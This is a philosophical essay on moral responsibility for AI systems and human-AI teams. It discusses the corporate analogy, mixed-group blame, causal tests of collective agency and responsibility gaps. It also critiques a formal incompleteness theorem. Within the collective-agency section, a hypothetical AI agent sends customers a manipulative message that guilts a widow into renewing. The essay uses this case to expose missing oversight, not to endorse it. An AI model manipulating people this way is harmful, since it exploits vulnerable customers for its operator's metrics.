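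The panel would be a poor candidate for blame anyway, because its members vote on two factual questions and it has no procedure for asking whether a loan would be wrong. The bank is a better candidate if it has a compliance department that can overrule the panel. The bank also has money to compensate the borrower.

### Corporations as a model for AI

List thinks that what philosophers have learned about corporations applies to AI systems, because both are non-human agents that can do great harm. He suggests that a corporation is a kind of AI that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. If an organisation can meet the three conditions for responsibility, being made of electronics can't by itself prevent a machine from meeting them.

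List recognises that a corporation's actions depend on what its members do, whereas people only build and operate an AI system, which may then act with little human input. He concludes that an AI system's actions may be even less attributable to people than a corporation's are, although its makers and operators are still responsible for their own roles. He also thinks that being responsible would not give a corporation or a machine the moral rights of a person, because those rights require at least the potential for conscious experience, which he believes corporations and the AI systems of 2021 lacked.

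On this basis, List proposes that in high-stakes settings such as medicine, finance and war, regulators should permit an autonomous AI system only if the system itself is fit to bear responsibility or legal representatives have taken on full responsibility for it. Either arrangement may need funds or insurance behind it. Where it is unrealistic to make the system a moral agent, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm it does even if they were not at fault. He wants to stop people from handing risky decisions to a machine and then escaping liability by claiming that "the algorithm did it".

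List described two ways to build a moral agent. Engineers could write moral rules into the system, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance. Or they could train it on examples of good decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgement but makes its behaviour harder to check. Language models can now discuss the moral reasons for and against an action, so conversability is less hypothetical than it was in 2021. But List's condition also requires the system to act on its moral judgements, and a fluent moral argument is weak evidence that it does.

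### Da Silva's objections

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Da Silva objects to both parts of the proposal. Requiring AI systems to be moral agents could keep useful ones off the market. Even the best hospitals often misdiagnose patients or injure them through treatment, so a system that diagnosed more accurately than doctors could save many lives even if it didn't understand right and wrong. Regulators could monitor its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

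List would allow this system if someone accepted liability for it, but Da Silva thinks that would be unfair. By hypothesis, the gap exists because no person or company is fully responsible, so making one of them fully liable assigns it more responsibility than it has. The harm could also be far greater than in the usual cases of strict liability, for example if an AI-directed military strike went wrong.

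Da Silva also doubts the parallel with corporations. Directors control a company and have agreed to be legally responsible for it. By contrast, programmers may lose touch with a medical system that keeps learning after its sale, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change. The most plausible people to hold liable are those who agreed to be responsible for the company that makes the system. But holding them liable is ordinary corporate law and doesn't depend on comparing AI systems to corporations. For medical AI, Da Silva would consider a no-fault insurance scheme that pays injured patients without finding anyone liable.

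The charge of unfairness is more convincing about blame than about payment. A company that sells a diagnostic system chose the risk, profits from the system and can insure itself, so we can require it to pay without implying that it did anything wrong. Da Silva is right, though, that requiring payment needs no new theory of AI responsibility.

Insurance has a different weakness. In *When to fill responsibility gaps*, Da Silva connects the demand to fill gaps with people's interests in having someone to blame and someone to compensate them, and insurance satisfies only the second. A patient whose cancer the system missed would receive money from the insurance fund, but no apology or explanation of why the system had misread her scan, so by Parks's standard nobody would have answered to her.

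### Whether a hybrid of people and machines can be responsible

Some philosophers have proposed that people and machines acting together can form a "hybrid agent" that meets the conditions for moral agency. Christian Neuhäuser suggested that the machines would then carry part of the responsibility. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) rejects both ideas.

They begin with robots, and rely on Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends on an agent's history as well as its present abilities. Two employees might be equally ruthless and reason in exactly the same way, but one became ruthless over many years of making her own choices, while someone brainwashed the other last night. We would hesitate to blame the second for her new values. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's history as a product of engineering deprives it of the autonomy that responsibility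 requires, even if it has every ability that a moral agent needs. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, robots cannot be partly responsible either.

This argument may also disqualify companies because of their history, since founders design them and lawyers write their constitutions. List cites Hakli and Mäkelä as opponents of moral responsibility for both robots and collective agents. Their position is consistent, but anyone who thinks the ferry company was to blame has a reason to doubt it.

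On List's view, a group's responsibility is not the sum of its members' shares. He compares the group to a person, whose muscles and visual cortex contribute to what she does without being responsible for it. If a person can be to blame when no part of her is, a group might be to blame even if its robot members are not. To rule out responsible hybrids, Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need more than the claim that robots are not moral agents.

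Both philosophers have since worked on a closer kind of hybrid. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues treat a person and the AI tools that extend her thinking as one coupled system. They argue that the tools can strengthen her moral agency, but can also undermine her autonomy and reduce her responsibility. This hybrid is more like Parks's care prosthesis than a committee, because it includes only one person and the question is how much she is still responsible for.

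### Where the humans must be in a mixed group

List compares AI systems with corporations, but AI systems are also starting to work inside them. Storrs-Fox (2024), in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents have replaced many engineers, managers and quality inspectors. He asks whether we could still blame the company for what it does, and argues as follows:

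1. An agent is to blame only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet has none.
2. Current and near-future AI systems have none either.
3. A company grasps moral matters through its human members, and it can still do so after AI agents join.
4. An agent is to blame for a particular act only if it was able to bring its moral grasp to bear on that act.
5. A mixed group is able to do this only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.

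So if Boeing had a thoughtful human board, but AI engineers took a dangerous shortcut and AI inspectors approved it, Boeing might not be to blame. Storrs-Fox sees this as a real threat, and wants regulators and company leaders to put humans in the right places. He also thinks we will often have reason to let AI agents act only as members of mixed groups, so that there is something to hold responsible.

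The second step is open to dispute. Altehenger and Menges (2024) conclude that we have a good, though not necessarily decisive, reason to extend our practices of blame to AI systems. This doesn't show that the systems grasp moral matters. But if future systems do, an AI inspector could supply what Storrs-Fox now expects from a human one. List would presumably welcome this. He allows that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its human members do, but he thinks the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the company as a whole responds.

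Storrs-Fox argues that blaming the individual people in a mixed group may not be enough. His example is the infected blood scandal, in which Britain's National Health Service (NHS) gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Many individuals were at fault, but each may have contributed little or understood only part of what was happening. He thinks only the British state was fully to blame, and that mixed groups could do harm in the same way.

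Another suggestion is to blame the human members as a group agent in their own right. Storrs-Fox gives the example of all the left-handed people in a company. They probably don't form a group agent, because as a group they have no goals of their own and nothing coordinates them apart from the company. Replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI agents would not turn them into a group agent.

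The loan panel supports Storrs-Fox's reply. Without the AI system, Priya and Tom would be tied on both premises, and if they voted on the loan itself, they would both refuse it. They did not approve the loan as a pair, so they cannot be blamed as a pair for approving it. His reply is weaker for a company whose directors meet, set policy and can switch off the AI agents, because those directors may well be a group agent themselves. Storrs-Fox claims only that many possible mixed groups contain no such human group.

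His argument still lacks its most important detail, an account of what counts as an appropriate role, which he promised to give in a later post. In July 2025, he gave a talk called "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?" at a workshop in Oxford, and that November his website listed a paper on group agency and AI as under review. In October 2026, the Institute for Ethics in AI's profile, *David Storrs-Fox*, included no paper on mixed groups among his selected publications.

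### Moral grasp and attentiveness

Storrs-Fox's condition resembles Parks's attentiveness in that both require humans in the right places, but the two differ when someone could have noticed a problem and did not.

Suppose the bank lets either officer stop any loan that seems wrong. One applicant's file shows that she is borrowing to send money to a man she has met only online, but Tom is tired and doesn't read that page. For Storrs-Fox, the panel can be blamed despite Tom's lapse, because it was able to apply moral understanding to the loan. Parks requires someone to use that ability, and nobody paid attention to the applicant, so for Parks the officers and the AI system did not genuinely share autonomy.

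Each requirement suits its purpose. Blame is mostly for failures, and if a group were to blame only when someone had noticed the problem, it could avoid blame by never looking. Parks describes a team that works as it should, which a team can't do if nobody is looking.

Conversely, a nurse may watch each patient closely but be unable to change the dose that software sets. She is attentive in Parks's sense, but she cannot use her understanding to influence the decision. Storrs-Fox's condition explicitly requires that power, whereas Parks's account covers it only through the word "integrated".

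They may also differ over what the humans have to understand. If a compliance officer's yearly review of the lending rules counts as an appropriate role, the bank could be to blame for a loan even though no human saw the application. Parks would object to that arrangement, just as he would object to the car whose engineer did all her noticing in advance.

Even a blameworthy group may be unable to answer for what it did. After the inquiry into the infected blood scandal reported in May 2024, the prime minister and the chief executive of NHS England apologised on behalf of the state and the NHS. They could do so because they had the authority to speak for those institutions. The state also had money for compensation. A freelancer and an AI agent she rents by the hour might work together closely enough to form a group agent, and that group might be to blame for something it did. But it would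 have no spokesperson and no funds of its own, so anyone it harmed would have to turn to the freelancer or to the company that supplied the AI agent.

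## How to test whether a team behaves as one agent

One way to test whether a freelancer and her rented AI agent form a group agent is to change their circumstances and watch how their joint behaviour changes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) develops this idea into a formal test. It defines a group as a collective agent when a model of the group as one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts what the group does, including after an outsider intervenes.

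Interventions matter because ordinary behaviour fits too many explanations. A van driver who takes the same road every morning may be looking for the quickest route or following a fixed list of turns. If the road closes, the first explanation predicts that the driver will look for another route, and the second doesn't.

The test concerns only behaviour, so a group can pass without the shared intentions that Bratman describes or the moral judgement that List requires for blame. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that it captures everything philosophers mean by agency.

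### A detailed model and a simplified one

A causal model consists of variables and rules for how each depends on the others, so we can work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. In a causal game, some of the rules are policies that agents choose to suit their goals. If a city introduces a toll, for example, a driver may change her policy for choosing routes because the old one no longer suits her goals. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly assume that each agent plays a "best response", a policy that best serves its own goal given everyone else's policies.

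An abstraction is a simpler model of the same system. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following any of its molecules. Here, the detailed model contains every member of the group with their own goals, and the simplified model replaces several members with one agent. Two translations connect the models: τ turns detailed outcomes into simplified ones, and ω does the same for interventions. The simplified model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

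P_detailed(τ(outcome) after i) = P_simplified(outcome after ω(i))

So intervening in the detailed model and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simplified model. The two models must also agree when nobody intervenes. If the detailed model has several stable outcomes, the simplified one must have the same ones.

This condition is strict enough that two agents with the same goal can fail it. In one example, each agent chooses 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing 0 is stable under best response, because neither agent gains by switching alone. But a single agent choosing both numbers would always pick two 1s, so the simplified model lacks one of the stable outcomes. The pair passes if each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice.

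### The actor and the critic

The main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates the reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Neither component has the goal of a high reward. The critic's goal is accuracy, so it does equally well by correctly predicting a poor reward, and the actor's goal is a high estimate.

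Suppose action A leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action B does so with probability 0.9. Otherwise the system ends up in state 0. State 1 brings a reward with probability 0.7 and state 0 with probability 0.1. An accurate critic's estimates are

A: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22
B: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

and the actor chooses B. Now swap the rewards, so that state 0 is the better one. The estimates become 0.58 for A and 0.16 for B, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same switch. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for any such probabilities, so their test counts the pair as one reward-seeking agent.

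*Discovering Agents* (2022) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had questioned whether diagrams of a system's decisions and goals are a reliable guide to its incentives. In one apparently reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system, only the critic appears as an agent. That diagram implies that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward, although it is trying to influence both. *Discovering Agents* treats the diagram as a modelling mistake and offers two accurate ones, one with two agents and a coarser one that shows the whole system as a single agent. The abstraction proof explains why the coarser diagram is legitimate.

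The result is limited in a way that matters for human teams, because the simplified model leaves out the critic and so cannot represent interventions on it. If an engineer froze the critic's estimates before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep choosing B, which the one-agent model could not predict. The actor and critic are therefore one agent only for a chosen set of interventions.

### Goals that explain nothing

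If we allow any goal, everything counts as an agent. A stone behaves like an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because any behaviour serves that goal equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two situations.

This excludes an ordinary thermostat, which List accepts as a very simple agent. A thermostat always responds to temperature by the same rule. If an electrician connected it to a cooler instead of a heater, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold.

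The same reasoning gives their non-emergence proposition. If none of the parts that make a supposed collective decision ever changes its policy, the whole is not a non-trivial agent. The proposition assumes that each intervention in the simplified model corresponds to a real one, and that the model does not merge different pieces of information on which the decision depends. Suppose that Priya, Tom and the AI system on the loan panel each apply fixed standards, whatever later happens to borrowers. The panel can then approve a loan that most of its members would refuse, but it is not a non-trivial agent.

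The proposition cannot show that agency emerges, and it applies only if none of the deciding parts adapts. People usually adapt at least a little, so the proposition will seldom rule out agency in a human-AI team. It may be more useful for simple automated systems.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues tried out the test in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen's payoff is

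a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the country's pollution and Q is the total for all five. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes extra pollution less and less worthwhile, and the third is the harm from the total. The values of a, b and d vary between citizens. An intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, reduces a by different amounts for different people.

The simplified model has only five agents, the countries. Each has a payoff of the same form with its own coefficients A, B and D, so its best choice is

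q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in A/B for each country. They then predicted the effects of 500 new interventions and compared their errors with those of a baseline that assumed no effect.

| Voting rule | How it works | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
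|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Payments make it worthwhile to report preferences honestly, and the country maximises its citizens' total payoff | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | The country follows one citizen chosen at random | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule was bound to do well because adding up the citizens' payoffs gives a formula of the same form. Each country is therefore an agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from the fitting. The median rule's success is more informative because it was not guaranteed. Even so, the citizens' coefficients came from the same narrow ranges, so the median citizen was probably close to the average one. A country split into two hostile camps would be a harder test.

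The baseline is also easy to beat because it ignores the intervention. A fairer comparison would be with a neural network of the same size that predicted pollution directly, without assuming anything about goals. If that network did equally well, treating countries as agents might still be a convenient summary, but the accuracy of the predictions would be poor evidence for treating them that way.

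The random dictator result fits the intuition that a country ruled by lottery has no stable goal, but it may also be partly due to the scoring. The consistency condition compares probabilities, whereas the simulation scored predictions of a single number, and no single number can predict a lottery's outcome well. Even the baseline's error was nearly four times as large under random dictator as under the other rules.

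### How the test might apply to a person and an AI agent

Jørgensen and colleagues leave applications to language-model agents for future work, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose a company rents out companion robots by the month. Dana, an analyst in the critic's position, forecasts how many customers will renew after receiving each type of message, and the company pays her for accuracy. An AI agent in the actor's position writes the messages and sends whichever type has the highest forecast.

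A researcher might suspect that together they maximise renewals. She could test this in four steps:

1. Change how customers respond, for instance by offering a discount that makes some messages more persuasive than before.
2. Keep the change in place for many weeks. An agent that learns only from past rounds cannot adapt to a change that lasts for one.
3. Fit the supposed goal to the pair's behaviour under some changes, then predict its behaviour under others.
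4. Compare these predictions with those of an equally flexible model that assumes no goal, and of models with other goals.

The last step needs carefully chosen interventions. If the messages that increase renewals also please customers, maximising renewals looks just like maximising satisfaction. The researcher would need a message that increases renewals but makes customers unhappy, to see whether the pair adopts it.

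Passing the test would still not prove that the goal was emergent. If Dana wanted renewals for their own sake, the pair might pass, but the goal would be hers. If neither she nor the agent had that goal, the company that set up the arrangement probably did, and a defender of the human-direction view could reasonably say that the pair was carrying out the company's purpose. The test can show what goal a team pursues, but finding out who gave it that goal requires looking beyond the team.

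### What experiments on human-AI groups have measured

The closest measurements on real human-AI teams concern synergy, which is information that the parts provide only together. Toss two coins and ask whether they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the answer, but together they settle it. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for its task. For a person and an AI system, they divide the information about an outcome into four parts:

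total = unique to the person + unique to the AI + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either party. The measurable quantities give only three equations for the four unknowns, so researchers must also choose a definition of redundancy. Several definitions exist, and some of the requirements behind them conflict.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models that are now old, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5 percent right. Allowing for people's ability and the difficulty of the questions, working with GPT-4o raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16 points, although it got only 39 percent right by itself. People working with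 GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, which scored 71 percent.

Some of this gain seems to come from the interaction. People improved even on questions that Riedl and Weidmann classed as unsolvable for the AI, meaning only that the AI was right no more than half the time. The AI could still have supplied information on those questions, so Riedl and Rosas go too far in inferring that it supplied almost none of its own. Better evidence comes from cases where the person and the AI were each likely to be wrong. In those cases, the pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by always following the more accurate partner (95 percent interval 0.9 to 8.1).

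Riedl and Weidmann also calculated synergy directly for 343 people who gave a provisional answer before consulting the AI, and found that it was positive. But their measure would be positive even if people chose blindly between their own answer and the AI's, so they looked at 1,395 cases in which only one of the two was right, judging the AI by its usual performance on the question. Someone who keeps her own answer 60 percent of the time, regardless of which answer is right, will keep 60 percent of her correct answers and adopt 40 percent of the AI's correct ones, so the two rates add up to 1. The actual rates added up to 1.47, so people had some ability to tell which answer was right.

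An earlier experiment on one-way advice shows why such checks are necessary. Some of its 1,621 participants saw an AI system's answer and explanation but could not discuss them. On logic questions, unadvised people scored 58.2 percent, the AI scored 65.0 and advised people scored 69.3, so the team beat its best member. However, Riedl and Weidmann could not confirm this advantage when they treated the logic questions as a sample from a larger pool. Across all three tasks, advised people also did worse than unadvised people on all 23 questions the AI got wrong. They gained mainly by following a system that was usually right.

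None of this shows that a team has a shared goal. The two coins have perfect synergy but no goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines emergent collective agency as new "capabilities or goals" that no single agent has. Capabilities and goals need different evidence, and the experiments with people bear on capabilities. Riedl and Rosas also conclude that only the human adapted to the partner. If so, a pair might pass the causal test because the person adapts, but the pair's goal would most likely be the person's own.

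Experiments with AI agents separate synergy from coordination more clearly. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents propose numbers that had to sum to a hidden target, telling them only whether their total was too high or too low. Synergy appeared across 200 groups with plain instructions, but these groups showed little stable coordination. Stable coordination appeared only when Riedl gave the agents personas and told them to think about what the others might do, and even then the success rate did not differ significantly between conditions. The test is also weak evidence about any particular group. The strong result came from pooling the groups, and by one measure only about 3.5 percent of them individually reached the usual threshold for significance, less than the 5 percent expected by chance.

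Mixed groups may behave differently, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) warns that researchers must study them directly. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) proposes comparing all-human, all-AI and mixed groups while holding other features fixed. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) made this comparison in networks of 25 storytellers, measuring the creativity and diversity of their stories. For *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), researchers put 5, 10 or 15 AI agents into each of 24 rooms of 20 players and measured how imbalance in the room varied with the number of agents. Both experiments measured group outcomes, but a group can produce an outcome without pursuing it, as drivers do when they cause a traffic jam.

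### Emergent agency without attentiveness or answerability

Suppose Dana's company introduces a message in which the robot tells customers it will be lonely without them. Renewals rise, Dana's forecasts rise with them, and the AI agent sends the message to everyone. Dana works from renewal figures and never reads the messages. The pair has changed its behaviour just as a single agent that wanted renewals would, so it passes the test. But nobody has noticed that a widow who meant to cancel now feels too guilty to do so. If the company has also given nobody the job of answering her complaint, the team lacks both human attentiveness and a channel for accountability.

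Passing the test could not have revealed either problem, because the simplified model contains renewals, customers' responses and a choice of message, but not Dana. The model would be the same if she read every message carefully and approved it, as long as the same messages went out. If she read them and refused to make forecasts for the manipulative one, the pair might stop behaving like an agent that maximises renewals, and so fail the test for that goal.

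Conversely, a therapist who uses the QT robot with an autistic child may watch the child closely, answer to the parents and decide everything the robot does. This team can meet all of Parks's conditions, although the robot adds no goal to the therapist's own. A team can therefore have either emergent agency or genuine shared autonomy without the other. The title of Parks's diagram obscures this difference by referring to emergent agency.

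The test could still help the people who should answer for a team. If the company ran it and found that the pair would sacrifice customers' welfare for renewals, its managers could no longer claim they had no warning.

But showing that a team behaves as one agent does not give the widow anyone to hold to account. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates moral agency from legal agency, which is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A corporation has legal agency because the law lets it own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Dana and the AI agent would gain none of these powers by passing a behavioural test, so the widow could not sue the pair as a single entity. If she asked Dana about the message, Dana could truthfully say that she had only made a forecast, and the agent's developer could say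 that the agent had only followed it.

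## The sceptical view: highly autonomous teams leave responsibility unassigned

Dana and the agent's developer can both tell the widow the truth and still leave her with nobody to hold responsible. Sceptics think that this is bound to happen once a team is autonomous enough, and that appointing someone to take responsibility would not help because nobody involved meets the conditions for being responsible.

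### Machines that keep learning after the sale

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to its user through an operating manual that specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

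Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning while in use. Suppose the lifts in an office tower adapt to traffic by trial and error, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. It also could not have designed out every mistake, because such a system learns by making them. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody can justly be held responsible.

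One reply is that the manufacturer can predict how often the lifts will fail, even if it can't predict when. Matthias rejects this in a footnote, because a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. But responsibility doesn't require such a guarantee. A manufacturer that expects occasional failures can warn its customers or add an override button. In another footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning.

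### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
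| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers who consider only a system's technical benefits |

Matthias's gap is a gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that it existed before learning machines, because bureaucracies and corporations also spread responsibility for a harm across many people who each have an excuse. AI adds to the problem by making systems harder to predict and explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to escape blame will take less care.

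Closing one gap does not necessarily close another. A hospital might discover that a technician carelessly mislabelled the scans used to train its software, and so know whom to blame for a wrong diagnosis. But the doctor might still be unable to tell the patient why the software misread her scan. Parks's third condition is mostly about this inability to explain the error.

Philosophers also disagree about what would count as a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace the disagreement to an older dispute. Some philosophers think people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control over their actions, and should be held responsible only if they have them. Others, following P. F. Strawson, think our practices of resenting, forgiving and holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found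 no author who took Strawson's side and also believed the gap exists.

### A theorem about leftover responsibility

In 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga set out to formalise the sceptics' worry. Their "accountability incompleteness theorem" concerns human-agent collectives, networks of people and AI agents. They draw an arrow from one member to another when the first one's output affects what the second does. The theorem applies only if the arrows form a feedback loop containing at least one person and one AI agent. In one of their examples, a diagnostic system informs a treatment system, which makes recommendations to a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic system.

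They measure two kinds of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy, x, is the weight of an agent's own policy in its behaviour:

behaviour = (1 − x) × human-aligned policy + x × the agent's own policy

Epistemic autonomy, e, is the fraction of the uncertainty about an agent's beliefs that observers cannot remove. Compound autonomy is the product of the two. The lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop is c.

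Tibebu and Shemtaga then propose four axioms for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

1. **Attributability.** Only members who make a difference to the outcome can have a share.
2. **Foreseeability.** A member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one member's share reaches a set minimum.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

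The proof considers an outcome that nobody outside the loop affects. By the first axiom, only the n members of the loop can have shares in it. A lemma states that none of them can foresee it with a probability above 1 − c, because every prediction depends on an AI agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. The second axiom therefore limits each share to 1 − c, so

total responsibility assigned ≤ n × (1 − c)

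Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when c > 1 − 1/n. The third axiom isn't needed for this result.

Suppose both AI systems in the hospital loop have executive and epistemic autonomy of 0.9. Their compound autonomy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is above the threshold of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Each member's share of responsibility is then at most 0.19, so the doctor and the two AI systems together take at most 0.57, and at least 0.43 is unassigned. If only people can be responsible, the doctor still takes at most 0.19, and at least 0.81 is unassigned.

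These autonomy levels are hypothetical. Compound autonomy is only 0.175 with the values that Tibebu and Shemtaga assume for their hospital. Their example of a financial trading team is closer to the threshold, at 0.62.

The formula has some odd consequences. If the hospital lengthened the loop from three members to six by passing each recommendation through three more people, the threshold would rise to 0.83 and the total could reach 6 × 0.19 = 1.14. The gap would disappear, although none of the newcomers need foresee any more than the doctor did. The usual worry is the opposite, that responsibility gets lost when too many people are involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga also regard a team with no loop as governable at any level of autonomy, which would include an agent that takes one instruction and works alone all night without feedback.

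### Information is not probability

The whole argument depends on the limit of 1 − c on foresight, and the proof of that limit fails. Its first step is that a member's knowledge reduces uncertainty about the outcome by at most a fraction 1 − c. Its second is that the probability of the outcome, given that knowledge, is therefore also at most 1 − c. The second step does not follow, because a very common outcome is easy to predict without any special information. If 95 percent of the hospital's patients recover, a visitor who knows only that figure can give the next patient a 0.95 probability of recovery, far above the supposed limit of 0.19.

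The appendix contains the term that the conclusion leaves out. One of its steps states that

foresight ≤ base rate + √(information / 2)

When information is zero, this leaves the base rate, which is 0.95 for the recovering patients. The limit of 1 − c is supposed to follow in the next step, but there is no explanation of why the base rate no longer appears.

The limit is also self-contradictory. Suppose we sort the outcomes of treatment into "harmed" and "not harmed". If only members of the loop affect the chance of harm, only they affect the chance of no harm, so the limit applies to both. The doctor could then assign a probability of at most 0.19 to each outcome, but her two probabilities have to add up to 1 because one of the outcomes must happen.

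Someone could avoid the contradiction by dividing outcomes into categories so narrow that each is improbable. The unassigned responsibility would then result from how the outcomes were divided, and would appear no matter how little autonomy the AI systems had.

Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipate a different objection, that real AI agents don't divide neatly into a human-aligned policy and a policy of their own. They reply that the theorem still holds approximately if the division is approximate, and they offer a version that doesn't need the division. Both replies still rely on the step from information to probability.

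### Why foresight should not cap responsibility

Even if the limit on foresight were correct, it would matter only if foresight capped responsibility as the second axiom requires. Suppose a surgeon operates while drunk, which gives her patient a 10 percent chance of dying, and he dies. The axiom allows her at most a tenth of the responsibility. Most of the responsibility for the death may then be unassigned, even though nobody else did anything wrong and no AI was involved.

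This example also undermines the other half of the result, that a fair division always exists below the threshold. The proof of that half assumes the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which Tibebu and Shemtaga justify with the necessary-element test for causal responsibility. The drunk surgeon easily passes that test, but passing it doesn't make the death any more probable.

They defend the axiom with the principle that "ought implies can". We shouldn't blame people for dangers they could not have known about, but the surgeon could have stayed sober whatever the odds of a death. To be blameworthy, she needed to foresee only that drinking endangered her patient, not that he would probably die. The same goes for a company that releases an AI agent knowing that it will occasionally do serious damage.

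### The people outside the loop

The hospital's managers bought the AI systems and decided how long the doctor has to check each recommendation. Engineers at two companies built the systems. All of these people can affect what happens to patients, but the theorem covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. By definition, then, designers and deployers have no responsibility for those outcomes.

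Tibebu and Shemtaga try to show in the appendix that every loop produces such outcomes. They argue that changing what an outsider does does not change the rules the loop's members follow. This is true but insufficient, because an outsider can also change the inputs to those rules. If a manager raises the maximum dose, the treatment system may recommend more of the drug while following the same rule. The argument works only for a loop that receives nothing from outside, and it is hard to think of a commercial AI system like that.

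The sceptic and the human-direction view disagree about whether past choices can make people responsible for what a system does now, so a sceptic cannot settle this by saying that the engineers' choices lie in the past and have become part of the background. A recent article on AIhub warns that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. Explaining the Tempe crash this way would mean examining Vasquez and the software while ignoring the engineers who wrote the braking delay and the managers who cut the crew to one.

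### What 3,000 simulated teams can confirm

Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random teams on a computer, each with five people and five AI agents. They calculated every team's compound autonomy and the size of its smallest loop, then its leftover responsibility from the formula

leftover = 1 − n × (1 − c)

The leftover was positive for every team above the threshold and zero for every team below it. This result was guaranteed, because the leftover is positive exactly when c > 1 − 1/n, which is the threshold written another way. The simulation therefore confirms that the program applied the formula correctly. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that it tests only internal consistency and that they would need measurements from real teams to learn more. A more useful simulation would have had each member predict the outcome and checked whether the predictions stayed within the limit.

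### Replies and the coalition proposal

A society might relax the completeness axiom and accept that some responsibility goes unassigned. If the shares need only add up to a fraction g, the threshold rises to 1 − g/n. The hospital would then pass with g = 0.5, because it can assign 0.57. Tibebu and Shemtaga object that an organisation that leaves responsibility unassigned looks just like one that has failed to find the responsible people.

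They also argue that transparency and audits cannot close the gap unless they reduce autonomy. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because making the AI systems less opaque would reduce their autonomy without limiting what they can do. By their own arithmetic, if better records reduced epistemic autonomy in the hospital from 0.9 to 0.7, compound autonomy would fall to 0.63 and the total could reach 3 × 0.37 = 1.11, which would close the gap.

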